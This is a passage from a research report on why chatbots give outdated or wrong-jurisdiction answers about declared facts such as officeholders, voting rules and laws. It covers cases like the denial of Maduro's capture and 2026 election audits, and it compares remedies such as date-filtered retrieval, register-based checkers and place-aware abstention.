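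The researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and its reply mentioned accuracy and making search more profitable. A chatbot has no reliable access to its developer's reasons, so the cause remains unclear.

### Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about it, along with the AI search service Perplexity. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," as quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Perplexity denied it too. The AI critic Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make the mistake.

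Wired called such answers "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed. When they put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) argues that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when it searched.

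Both explanations are partly right. The wrong answer came from old training data, but a search would probably have corrected it. The Tow Center's explanation is more useful because every major chatbot company now advertises web search, and users who have read the advertisements will expect the chatbot to search when they ask about this morning's news.

The evidence for this is still only two attempts, two days apart. By 5 January far more articles were available, and OpenAI could have adjusted its routing after Wired's story appeared. A shortage of news can't fully explain the first failure, since two competing products answered correctly that same morning, presumably by searching. A better test would repeat the question many times within an hour and record whether each reply followed a search.

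A Perplexity spokesperson gave Wired a different reason, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center understands this to mean that the system used less computing power on the answer. Users could not have known this, because the reply looked like any other.

Maduro was in American custody regardless of what any government declared, but whether he was still president was a matter of institutional declaration, and capturing a president does not by itself remove him from office. Even before the raid, the answer depended on which authority one consulted, because the United States had refused to recognise Maduro as president since 2019 while Venezuela's institutions continued to do so. After the raid, Venezuela's supreme court ordered the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over as acting president.

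Perplexity's reply treated Maduro's capture and his status as president as a single question. It denied that the United States had captured him and added that "he remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". Columbia Journalism Review calls this technically accurate because of the date. That seems too generous, because the date applies only to the claim about the presidency, while the denial of the capture reads as a statement about the present. The reply also named no authority for the claim about the presidency and suggested that the user had fallen for misinformation. Even if Perplexity could not find out who held the office that morning, it could have reported the capture and said that the presidency was unclear.

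Skipping a search also seems to lower accuracy on less dramatic questions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, tested six models on voting rules. The models could search the web, but some answers cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of those answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of all answers in English and 55% in Spanish. Models may skip the search more often on certain kinds of question, so the lack of a search may not explain the whole difference.

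### Voting rules in ten states

American voting rules are declared facts that each state sets for itself. Legislators and courts often change them between elections, and a voter who follows last year's rule may lose their vote. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. In June 2026 they asked each model 15 ordinary questions per state, in English and in Spanish, and compared the replies with answers they had compiled from official sources.

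Pennsylvania asks voters to date the outer envelope of a mail ballot. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that officials could not reject an otherwise valid ballot for a wrong or missing date. All six models still gave the old rule in at least one of the two languages.

In Arizona, officials contact voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't seem to match the one on file. Five of the six models told voters they had five business days after the election to fix the problem, but a temporary law had cut this to five calendar days for the elections of 2024 to 2026. Election Day was Tuesday 3 November 2026, so the deadline was Sunday the 8th, not Tuesday the 10th. A voter who waited for the election office to open on Monday would have been too late. Because the law is temporary, the models' answer could become correct again after 2026 unless legislators act.

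Outdated advice carried less risk in Minnesota. Voters there used to need a registered Minnesota voter or a notary to witness an absentee ballot. Since 2024 any adult US citizen can be the witness, but models often repeated the old requirement. Someone who followed that advice and found a registered voter would still have cast a valid ballot. The advice would have harmed a voter who gave up because they knew no one suitable.

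These cases closely fit the definition of an outdated answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated answers most often, in 20% of its English replies, perhaps partly because it often got the year wrong. In 36 replies, it called the current election cycle the 2025 cycle. Companies often put the current date in a consumer chatbot's hidden instructions. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which don't necessarily include those instructions, so people who used DeepSeek's own app may have seen fewer of these mistakes.

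### The October audit

The largest of the voting audits covered 63 close races in the 2026 midterms. The firm Dewey Digital carried it out for a nonprofit, and Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) summarize the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers put popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to seven products. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers on candidates, policies and voting rules.

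In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong about a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter in a way that mattered, such as by making them miss a deadline. The second figure is the better guide to harm, though the other errors still count against a product's accuracy.

The audits produced quite different rates:

| Audit | Period | What the researchers tested | Answers outdated or wrong |
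|---|---|---|---|
| States United | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT and Google, six states | 8.2% and 6.9% |
| States United | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google, three states | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Six models, ten states | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Seven products, states with close races | 13.9% |

The table does not show that errors rose during 2026, because the studies tested different things. States United asked routine questions, such as the date of a primary, while de la Fuente and colleagues looked for states where the rules had recently changed. The October audit also included products that the others did not test. None of these figures estimates how often a typical American voter gets a wrong answer.

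Differences between products are more informative, because every product in an audit got the same questions. In the October sample, one in three of Claude's answers on voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Across all subjects, Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. OpenAI's model also did better than Anthropic's in the earlier audit, where 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

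De la Fuente and colleagues accessed both models through developer interfaces, which they warn may lack the election safeguards that companies add to their consumer products. The gap between the two companies' apps may therefore differ from the gap in the earlier audit.

A single rate for October, the month sampled, may also average results from two versions of a product, and most voters may have used the better one. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that Claude would draw on official voting data from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). OpenAI had planned a similar arrangement for the autumn, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

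Anthropic's own figures suggest that many people asked about the election late. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in one week before mid-October were specifically about elections or voting. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was above 5% on Election Day, and that most people who asked about the election wanted information. An audit that ended in October would miss this peak, when it is too late to correct a wrong polling time.

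Chatbots served Spanish speakers worse in both audits, but in different ways. In the October audit, 32% of Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. De la Fuente and colleagues mostly found omissions. Spanish replies often gave the main rule correctly but left out an exception or a deadline. Checking only whether each stated fact was true would have missed much of this gap.

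### Former officeholders

Election audits cover one country's rules. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, organised a wider study with the BBC. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 media organisations in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages.

Some errors concerned who held an office. Journalists at DW, Germany's international broadcaster, received an answer that named Olaf Scholz as Chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. Another answer named Jens Stoltenberg as secretary general of NATO, though Mark Rutte had held the post since October 2024. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that ChatGPT gave Francis as the current pope several months after his death, and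 that Gemini misreported changes to a law on disposable vapes.

The three answers about officeholders were all once correct, which fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that small open models often favoured the former holder of a post. Stoltenberg led NATO for ten years, so a model's training data will contain far more text linking him to the job than linking Rutte to it. A search should have corrected the error, since Rutte's appointment was easy to find.

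The papal example also shows why systems should treat events and declared facts separately. Francis's death ended his papacy without any declaration. His successor, Leo XIV, became pope only when he accepted his election by the cardinals 17 days later. In between, the correct answer to "Who is the pope?" was "nobody". A system that always names an officeholder would have got this wrong even if its data included the death.

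We can't tell from the study how common such mistakes are. The EBU (2025) reports major accuracy problems in 20% of answers, but this category combines outdated information with invented details and covers every kind of news. Gemini's much-quoted rate of 76% for significant problems of any kind came largely from poor sourcing. Broadcasters also have an interest in the result because chatbots compete with them for readers, so there is reason for caution about broad ratings such as "significant issue". This hardly affects the examples, which anyone can check.

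### Overruled cases in legal research tools

Products built for professionals have given outdated answers even when they did search. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve documents before answering. Depending on the tool, about 17% to 33% of answers were false or cited a source that did not support them. The companies have since changed these products, so the rates apply only to the versions tested.

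When researchers asked what standard applies to abortion restrictions under the US Constitution, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in June 2022.

Search software typically looks for passages that resemble the question. American courts applied *Casey* to abortion laws for thirty years, so their opinions closely resemble a question about abortion restrictions. The text of those opinions did not change when the Court overruled the case, so a tool needs another document reporting the overruling, or a record of each case's status, to exclude them. Requiring every product to search would have prevented only the Venezuela failure, which had a different cause.

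### Comparison with the experiments

De la Fuente and colleagues counted outdated answers separately from other errors. In English, 6% of answers were outdated and another 6% were inaccurate in some other way. On Nicolaysen's Norwegian test, by contrast, Opus 5.5 answered from memory and probably invented values much more often than it gave outdated ones. Search may account for some of the difference, because a model that has found an official page, even an old one, can answer from it instead of guessing. The comparison is loose, though, because the audit's "inaccurate" label also covers replies that state a conditional outcome as automatic, an error with no equivalent in a question about a tax rate.

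Some answers are hard to place in either group. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the 2026 election as 4 November. No authority ever set that date, so the answer was invented, but Election Day fell on 4 November in 2025, and the model may have attached the old day to the new year. To find the cause of an error, an auditor would have to compare each part of the answer with earlier rules, much as Nicolaysen's scorer compares whole values.

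The audits also support the finding from Chinese civil cases that models can learn a rule and still fail to apply it. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was specifically about the digits, 10 of 12 replies mentioned this fallback. Of the 36 replies to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and only four explained the fallback. A voter who didn't already know about the digits would have had no reason to ask about them.

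Chatbots can also give outdated answers long after a rule changes, as they did with Bangladesh's repealed security law. Fortune (2024) reported that when election officials and researchers tested five chatbots in January 2024, four wrongly said that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before an election. Nevada had allowed registration on Election Day since 2019, so a recent knowledge cutoff would not have been enough to prevent the error.

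These audits reveal little about wrong-authority answers. Most questions about voting rules named the state, which should make such errors rarer, but Curran and colleagues found many mistakes about Sydney's law even when the question named Sydney. The larger problem is that the scoring categories don't separate wrong-authority answers from other errors. If a model gave Ohio's deadline to a voter in Michigan, de la Fuente and colleagues would have marked the reply inaccurate, just like a reply that matched no state's law. They also report that models repeatedly suggested anyone could return another voter's ballot. This may be a wrong-authority error, since some states allow it and others treat it as a crime. Checking each inaccurate answer against the rules of the other nine states would show how many errors were of this kind.

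## Remedies that have been tested

Searching for documents corrects an outdated answer only if the search returns the right version of the right authority's rule. Most retrieval systems choose passages by how closely their wording resembles the question. This works well for finding the right subject, but it often can't tell apart two versions of the same clause.

### Why similar wording misleads

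A typical system turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. It then ranks the passages by cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage d:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

The simplest embedding has a 1 for every word a text contains and a 0 for every other word. The similarity of two texts is then the number of distinct words they share, divided by the square root of the product of their distinct word counts.

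In this example, Northland and Southland are invented states. A pharmacist in Northland asks about a sale on 1 March 2026: "May a pharmacist dispense five refills of gabapentin?"

| Passage | Authority | Valid time | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist may dispense five refills of gabapentin. | Southland | From 2018 | 1.00 |
| A pharmacist may dispense no more than five refills of gabapentin. | Northland | 2019 up to 1 July 2025 | 0.85 |
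| A pharmacist may dispense no more than two refills of gabapentin. | Northland | From 1 July 2025 | 0.75 |

The question has eight words, and the Southland rule has the same eight. Northland's old rule also contains all eight but has 11 words, so it scores 8 ÷ √(8 × 11), or 0.85. The rule that answers the question comes last because the pharmacist remembered the old number and used it in the question. A system that passed on only the top result would give the wrong authority's rule, and one limited to Northland would give an outdated rule.

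Real embeddings capture more than shared words, but they have the same difficulty when a legislature changes only one number in a clause. Filtering passages before ranking them avoids this problem. If the system keeps only rules from Northland whose valid time includes 1 March 2026, one passage remains, and the answer is no. For a sale on 1 March 2025, the same filter would keep only the five-refill rule.

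The filter relies on the authority, date and applicability fields of the bitemporal records described earlier.

### Tests of dated retrieval

Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard rate of corporate tax at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) collected 32,436 dated versions of French tax provisions and wrote questions about figures that had since changed. They scored 11 models on 209 questions, and a correct answer had to give both the right article and the exact figure for the date.

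| What the models received | Correct answers, average |
|---|---|
| No documents | 3.0% |
| The current text of the right article | 2.7% |
| Dated versions that the full system found by itself | 98.3% |
| The right article in the version for the date | 99.1% |

The full system uses similarity and keywords to pick five articles, then looks up the version of each that was in force on the date in the question. All 11 models, including fairly weak ones, scored above 95% with it.

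The low scores in the first two rows are weak evidence of how models do on ordinary questions, because Cymbler and colleagues had dropped every question that any model answered from memory in four attempts, and had checked that the current text lacked the right figure for all but one of the rest. The 98.3% result is more informative, but 84% of the questions contained the article number, which made them easy to search for.

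Prior and colleagues' German questions are harder because the model has to find the provision relevant to a story and apply it. Their system extracts the date from the story and searches only the versions in force on that date. They tried two ways of choosing among those versions, by similarity and by showing the model the statute's table of contents. The results table gives the share of answers that got full marks for using the right version.

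| Model | Law that governs | From memory | Web search | Dated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Amendment after the cutoff | 13.9% | 16.5% | 73.0–74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Amendment after the cutoff | 5.2% | 55.7% | 70.4–71.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version | 34.5% | 45.1% | 47.8–55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 15.0% | 62.8% | 68.1–73.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older version | 12.4% | 15.0% | 46.9–47.8% |

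Dated retrieval beat web search for every model, though only narrowly for some. ChatGPT-5.2 scored low partly because it declined to answer 11 to 15 of the 113 questions about older versions, even when it had the documents. Web search did noticeably better on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because search engines favour recent pages. The date filter seems to matter, because accuracy fell substantially when Prior and colleagues removed it for part of the test.

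Having the right text did not guarantee good legal reasoning. With dated retrieval, both models reached the correct outcome in at least 83% of cases involving the recent amendments, but got full marks for their reasoning in only about half. Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can get the outcome right by luck.

Each test covers only one country's law, so neither shows whether filtering by issuing authority works as well as filtering by date.

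### Rulings that leave the text unchanged

Filtering legal text by date fails when a court changes what a rule means without changing its words, as Brazil's Supreme Court has done with the presumption of innocence. The filter returns the same constitutional provision for 2017 and 2020 when someone asks whether Brazil could imprison a defendant after a second court had upheld the conviction. But the answer is yes for 2017 and generally no for 2020, because the court reversed its position in 2019.

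To cover such cases, de Martim represents both binding rulings and amendments as transforms(e, s⁻, s⁺), where event e ends state s⁻ and begins state s⁺. A state can be a text or a binding interpretation of it. To answer the question about 2017, the program finds the interpretation in force that year and can list the rulings that led to it.

The argument for storing rulings this way is that only acts the legal system recognises, such as statutes and binding rulings, can change a rule's status. Someone has to record those acts, because a program can't infer that a rule has lost its force from how often people mention it or how recent the documents are.

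The current interpretation of a rule can also depend on the kind of case. In 2024 the Brazilian court relied on a different clause of the Constitution to allow immediate imprisonment after a jury's verdict, and left its general rule of 2019 in place. A database that stores only one current interpretation would be wrong about either jury trials or all other trials. De Martim's lookup therefore takes a provision, a date and a legal context.

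This proposal is based on reasoning, and no measured comparison supports it. It should prevent errors like Lexis+ AI's description of an overruled abortion case as current law. A direct test would ask a system the same dated questions twice, once with the rulings in its database and once without them.

### Models that check whether a source is current

A company can also have a second model check each answer before the user sees it, often with help from a register of which documents have replaced which. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what such a checker adds to the register. Its main test used RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards. Whether an RFC is obsolete is a declared fact, and an official index lists the replacements.

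The researchers took 48 replacements from the index and wrote four answers for each to the question of which document specifies something on a given date:

| Document the answer cites | Date in the question | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The old document | After its replacement | No |
| The new document | After the replacement | Yes |
| The old document | Before its replacement | Yes |
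| An old document from another pair, updated but never replaced | After the update | Yes |

The last two detect a checker that objects to any old document. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B found 42 of the 48 replaced citations, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that cited the old document before it was replaced.

In the main test, the four checkers always saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, minus any sentence announcing the replacement. Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the checker named the cited document and gave its replacement as the reason. They then varied a single line from the register.

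When the line was correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 replaced citations, and Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A lookup that flags every document the register marks as replaced, without using a model, also catches all 48. The line did reduce false alarms about documents that were only updated. From the texts alone, each checker wrongly flagged six to nine of these 48 documents. With the line, Claude wrongly flagged four and the others none.

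Next, the researchers deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from the register, so its entries listed the replaced documents as still in force. The lookup missed all 24. The checkers still had both documents in front of them and could have noticed the problem. The table shows how many of the 24 they caught with each way of presenting the same faulty entry.

| Checker | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | "In force", with a warning about gaps |
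|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

A register with gaps was worse than no register for these citations. Gemini lost 22 of its 23 catches and approved, without comment, every answer it missed. All four checkers also lost catches when the researchers deleted a second random set of 24 entries, half of which were also in the first set.

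The third column matters for anyone designing a register. "No replacement recorded" is true even when the register has a gap, and it resembles the "unknown" that a careful database would return, but it did not restore any checker to its earlier level. A warning that the register omitted some replacements worked much better for three of them, but their false alarms about updated documents also returned to roughly the level seen with the texts alone. The warning probably made these models rely on the documents again, since a model that weighed both sources would have had no reason to doubt more of the correct entries.

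Trusting an official-looking register is reasonable when nothing suggests that it has gaps, so the misses don't prove that the models failed to detect the conflict. In a later run, Shah and colleagues let the checkers report that the register and the documents disagreed. Gemini reported a disagreement for 14 of the 24 citations, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none.

Judging by these figures, a company would probably do better to run the lookup, separately show the checker only the documents, and flag an answer if either finds a replacement. The researchers did not test this arrangement. With half the entries missing, it would catch 47 of the 48 replaced citations using Gemini or GPT-5.5, 41 using Claude and 37 using Gemma. When the models read the faulty "in force" line, Gemini caught 25, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught 33 each, and Gemma caught 23. The company would still have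 to accept the false alarms that come with reading the texts alone.

These cases may be easier to catch than those in law. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new documents had nearly the same title, and Gemma caught only two of the other 15 from the texts. The researchers also deleted entries at random, while a real register is more likely to be missing recent changes or those from a particular issuer.

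### A register built from Indian solar rules

Shah and colleagues had first tried the method on rules for rooftop solar panels in India, where nobody publishes a consolidated version. An AI pipeline extracted a register of 186 changes from 111 documents. The checkers reviewed decisions on invented applications, some of which relied on a replaced clause. The researchers compared four conditions:

1. The checker saw the text of the old clause and the current one.
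2. It also saw the amending text, in the words of the document that made the change.
3. It saw the two clauses and, instead of the amending text, a one-line register status for each clause the decision cited.
4. A fixed rule flagged every cited clause that the register marked as replaced, with no model involved.

The table lists catches, then false alarms on matching correct decisions, for the two open models that the researchers chose in advance as the capable ones.

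| Condition | Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Clause texts | 33%, 40% | 24%, 45% |
| Clause texts and amending text | 30%, 36% | 33%, 45% |
| Clause texts and register status | 79%, 23% | 64%, 43% |
| Register rule without a model | 79%, 13% | 79%, 13% |

The rule without a model did at least as well as either checker on both measures. It missed three of the 14 replaced clauses (21%) because the register had no entry for them. The amending text helped little, although it described the change.

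The false-alarm figures are unreliable because human reviewers accepted only 23 of the 40 supposedly correct decisions they examined, so a checker that objected to one of the other 17 may have been right. The comparison also favored the rule, which can raise only one kind of objection, while a model can object to anything. When the researchers counted only objections about whether a clause was valid or applied to the case, most of the gap between Gemma and the rule disappeared. They treat the whole Indian study as descriptive and base their conclusions on the RFCs.

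Building a register automatically can introduce errors. In a random check of 34 extracted changes, reviewers judged that five were not changes. Shah and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models merged amendments into statutes and got the text exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

### Training with place labels

Filters and checkers act after training. Another approach is to keep information about each document's source in the training data. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) put the web address, country and continent at the top of each article in a collection of English-language news, then trained models on it from scratch. They trained control models of the same design on the same amount of text, 41.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), without the labels.

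To test them, the researchers wrote 1,700 questions whose wording leaves out the country, such as which department people usually cite for official population statistics. The answer in Sri Lanka is the Department of Census and Statistics. The researchers paired each question with two countries that have different answers and asked it once for each, naming the country in lines above the question. A model passed if it preferred the right country's answer both times.

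| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The models in both columns received the country with the question, so the difference of about two or three points is the effect of the training labels. Mukherjee and colleagues also report larger gains, of 6.7 and 9.2 points, in ordinary accuracy on these questions. But that control model had no labels in training and no country with the question, so much of the improvement may come from naming the country. MAPLE makes a model somewhat better at using a stated place but doesn't help it guess a place that nobody has given.

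The effect was positive at both sizes, but the researchers trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of it. Even the best model switched correctly on less than a quarter of the questions. The models are also tiny by current standards, so the results don't show how much a large model would gain.

The web address was the most useful label. In a related test of how well models predicted unseen news text, the address alone gave nearly all the benefit of the three labels combined, perhaps because about 43% of the addresses contain a country code. Developers often discard addresses when they prepare training text, and keeping them would take little effort if done before training starts. Adding them to a finished model would mean training it again. Training a model with one billion parameters took about five days on four specialised processors,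 and a commercial model would need far more computing time.

Labels did not make up for missing documents. When the researchers left out all documents from one continent, the models predicted its news less well, with or without labels. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that labeling documents with publication dates, as well as places, could help a model tell one president's term from another's. That would address outdated answers, but they have not tested it.

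### Refusing when the place doesn't fit

A system can also check whether the text it found applies to the place in the question, and decline to answer if it doesn't. *GeoRisk-RAG* (Ravi, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for questions about wildfires, where rules can differ between neighbouring towns. Ashland, Oregon, for instance, bans planting highly flammable trees and shrubs within 30 feet of a building, while Bend, in the same state, has no such rule.

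The system uses Wikidata to find the larger areas that contain each place. It then counts the steps from the place in the question, and from the place in the passage, up to the smallest area that contains both. The distance is the sum of the two counts. It ranks passages by distance first and uses similarity only to break ties. For a question about Ashland, with a simplified chain from city to county to state, the rule works like this:

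| Passage concerns | Steps up from Ashland | Steps up from the passage's place | Distance | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashland | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answer |
| Oregon | 2 | 0 | 2 | Answer with a warning |
| Bend | 2 | 2 | 4 | Abstain |

The system answers if the two places match, warns if one contains the other, and abstains if they are separate places within the same larger area.

Ravi and colleagues tested the new system on questions from a set of 449 that they had drawn from official advice pages. On questions whose answer depends on location, its rate of false confidence was 0.009, compared with 0.090 for systems that ranked passages by similarity. About 220 of the 449 questions depend on location, so if the rates cover all of them, the new system had about two such failures and the others about 20. A system that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little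 without some measure of usefulness. People also preferred the new system's answers, which suggests that it did not achieve the reduction merely by refusing.

The rule's map of places is only a rough substitute for a map of authorities. Oregon's drug schedule fully binds a pharmacist in Ashland, but the rule would attach a warning to it because Oregon is broader than Ashland. The rule also ignores dates. Michigan's 2019 press release on gabapentin exactly matches a question about Michigan, so the system would answer from it without a warning and give the old status.

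### Choosing between the remedies

The remedies address different errors. The table includes some judgements that go beyond what the researchers measured.

| Remedy | Outdated answers | Invented answers | Wrong-authority answers | Main cost | Needs a complete register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on date and authority | Strong evidence for the date filter | Should reduce them by supplying the text | Should help, but untested | Dated versions of every rule | Yes |
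| Rulings stored as events | Should help, but untested | Little direct effect | Helps if the record includes the court and scope | Legal experts' time | Yes, including rulings |
| Checker with a register | Strong when the register is correct | Untested | Untested | A second model call for each answer | Yes, and gaps can make the checker worse |
| Place labels in training | Untested with dates | Little direct effect | Small gains in small models | A new training run | No |
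| Abstaining by place | No | May prevent some when no suitable text exists | Good evidence on wildfire questions | Place data and more refusals | No, but documents need places |

Among remedies for outdated answers, the date filter has the best evidence and should usually be tried first where a government publishes old versions of its laws. France has an official service that supplies every version with its dates. Germany has no official public machine-readable database of past consolidated statutes, so Prior and colleagues relied on a privately run website. A company without an official source has to pay someone to check the versions or accept some errors.

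Where the register is good, a lookup costs less than a checking model and was about as accurate in these tests. The model is worth paying for mainly when documents may be missing from the register. Such documents could make up most of the collection for many agencies and small jurisdictions. A company should test the checker on deliberately deleted entries before relying on it.

When a mistake could hurt someone, it is sensible to also have the system abstain from answering based on place. This rule should use the issuing authority's scope rather than distance on a map, and it should be combined with a date filter. Place labels are a long-term option for developers, who could easily keep web addresses, but the gains so far are too small for labels to replace retrieval.

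Adding a hint to the prompt takes almost no effort and needs no register, but the models given a hint in TALD-Bench still did much worse on old disputes than on new ones. Filters can't help if the product doesn't search, as happened when ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture. Even a system that always searches needs a date and an authority to filter by, and many users supply neither.

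## Which authority and date to assume when a question names neither

People who ask "Is gabapentin a controlled drug?" usually know where they are and what they plan to do, so they leave out the country and the date. A chatbot often has neither piece of information, so it needs a default country and a default date.

### Six possible defaults

One option is to assume the law of the place where the user is. Most people who ask about a rule want to know what binds them, and a phone can report its location. Google Maps already chooses its labels this way. Wang and Suresh found that models tend to describe American rules when a topic is raised in English. A location default would improve on this, since someone in Kenya who asked in English about voting would at least get Kenyan law.

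The model could instead look for the authority with power over the matter in question. This approach best matches what makes a declared fact true, since only Britain decides which medicines people may bring into Britain. But a question doesn't always reveal what the matter is. Someone who asks about gabapentin may be writing a prescription, packing a suitcase or revising for an exam.

When governments disagree, an international body is an appealing authority to assume because it belongs to neither side. Such a body can sometimes bind governments, as when UN members have to apply the Security Council's sanctions, but it has no power over most everyday matters, such as the voting age.

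Using the law that binds the provider has practical advantages. Regulators can fine a company that breaks it, the company's lawyers already know it, and users everywhere would get the same answer. But most users' questions have nothing to do with where the company is headquartered.

Reporting every main position avoids guessing and can alert users to a disagreement they hadn't heard of, but the answer quickly gets long. A full answer on gabapentin would have to cover fifty states and nearly two hundred countries.

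The model can also ask the user, since only the user knows what the answer is for. "Which country are you travelling to?" takes seconds to answer, though "Under which authority?" would puzzle many people. A model writing the summary above a page of search results can't wait for a reply.

Today's date is a sensible default for most questions in the present tense. If the user mentions an act, such as a journey or a payment, the date of that act usually matters more.

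### A traveller, a compliance officer and a student

A traveller in Detroit writes, "I fly to London on Friday. Is gabapentin a controlled drug?" A compliance officer at a London bank, checking a dollar payment that went through New York on 12 December 2024, asks, "Is Hayat Tahrir al-Sham a banned organisation?" A student asks, "Is Kashmir part of India?"

| Default | Traveller | Compliance officer | Student |
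|---|---|---|---|
| Law where the user is | Misleads, because Michigan doesn't control the drug and Britain does | Misses American law | "Yes" in Delhi, but not in Lahore |
| Authority over the subject | Works | Works if it covers both countries | Fails, because no body can settle the matter for everyone |
| International body | Misleads, because the UN schedules don't list gabapentin | Misses the separate British and American lists | Gives no yes or no |
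| Law binding an American provider | Misleads, because federal law doesn't control the drug | Misses British law | Gives Washington's view to a student who may live elsewhere |
| Every main position | Buries the British rule in a long list | Works, because only three lists matter | Works if it includes who governs what |
| Question back | Unnecessary, because she has named London | Useful if the officer leaves out the payment's date or route | Unhelpful if the student doesn't know there is a dispute |

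The wrong answer to the traveller is dangerous partly because it is true in Detroit, so a model could cite good sources for "no" and she would have little reason to doubt it. A short, correct answer would be: "Yes, in the UK it is a Class C controlled drug. You can bring less than three months' supply for your own use without a licence, but you should carry your prescription or a doctor's letter. It isn't controlled in Michigan." If she had written only that she was going abroad, the model should have asked where.

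The officer wrote "is" but needs the group's status on 12 December 2024. An answer for December 2026 would be that neither Britain nor the United States still lists the group, and the bank might wrongly clear the payment. A better answer is: "Yes, the group was on the British, American and UN lists on 12 December 2024. The United States removed it in July 2025 and Britain in October 2025, and neither removal was backdated." This doesn't settle whether the payment was lawful, because a licence or a humanitarian exemption may have covered it. If the bank has to explain why nobody stopped the payment, the officer will also need an answer based on record time, meaning what the bank's screening software showed that day.

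A model could tell the student, "India governs the largest part of Kashmir and claims all of it. Pakistan governs another part and disputes India's claim, and China governs a third part. The UN Security Council called in 1948 for a vote on the region's future, but the vote never took place." If the student has an exam in India, the model may also need to say that the examiner will probably expect India's official position.

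A fairly simple order of steps works for all three users, although no single default does. If the user mentions an act, the model should apply the law and the date that govern that act. Otherwise it should assume the law where the user is and today's date, and mention both. If no body has the power to settle the question, it should report who is in control and what the main parties claim. It should ask the user to clarify only when the plausible answers differ, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the conversation doesn't help it choose.

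### What developers' rules say

In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, for example, the model should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and offer to cover a different Rochester. Replying only "New York or Minnesota?" counts as a violation. But if a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the model should ask which team they mean or cover the possibilities, unless it remembers which team they support.

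The Rochester method suits many declared facts, but the model needs to state its assumption in the answer itself, because the user may not be able to spot a wrong one. A user in Minnesota who gets a list of New York colleges will notice the mistake at once, but the traveller can't tell that "gabapentin isn't controlled" describes Michigan.

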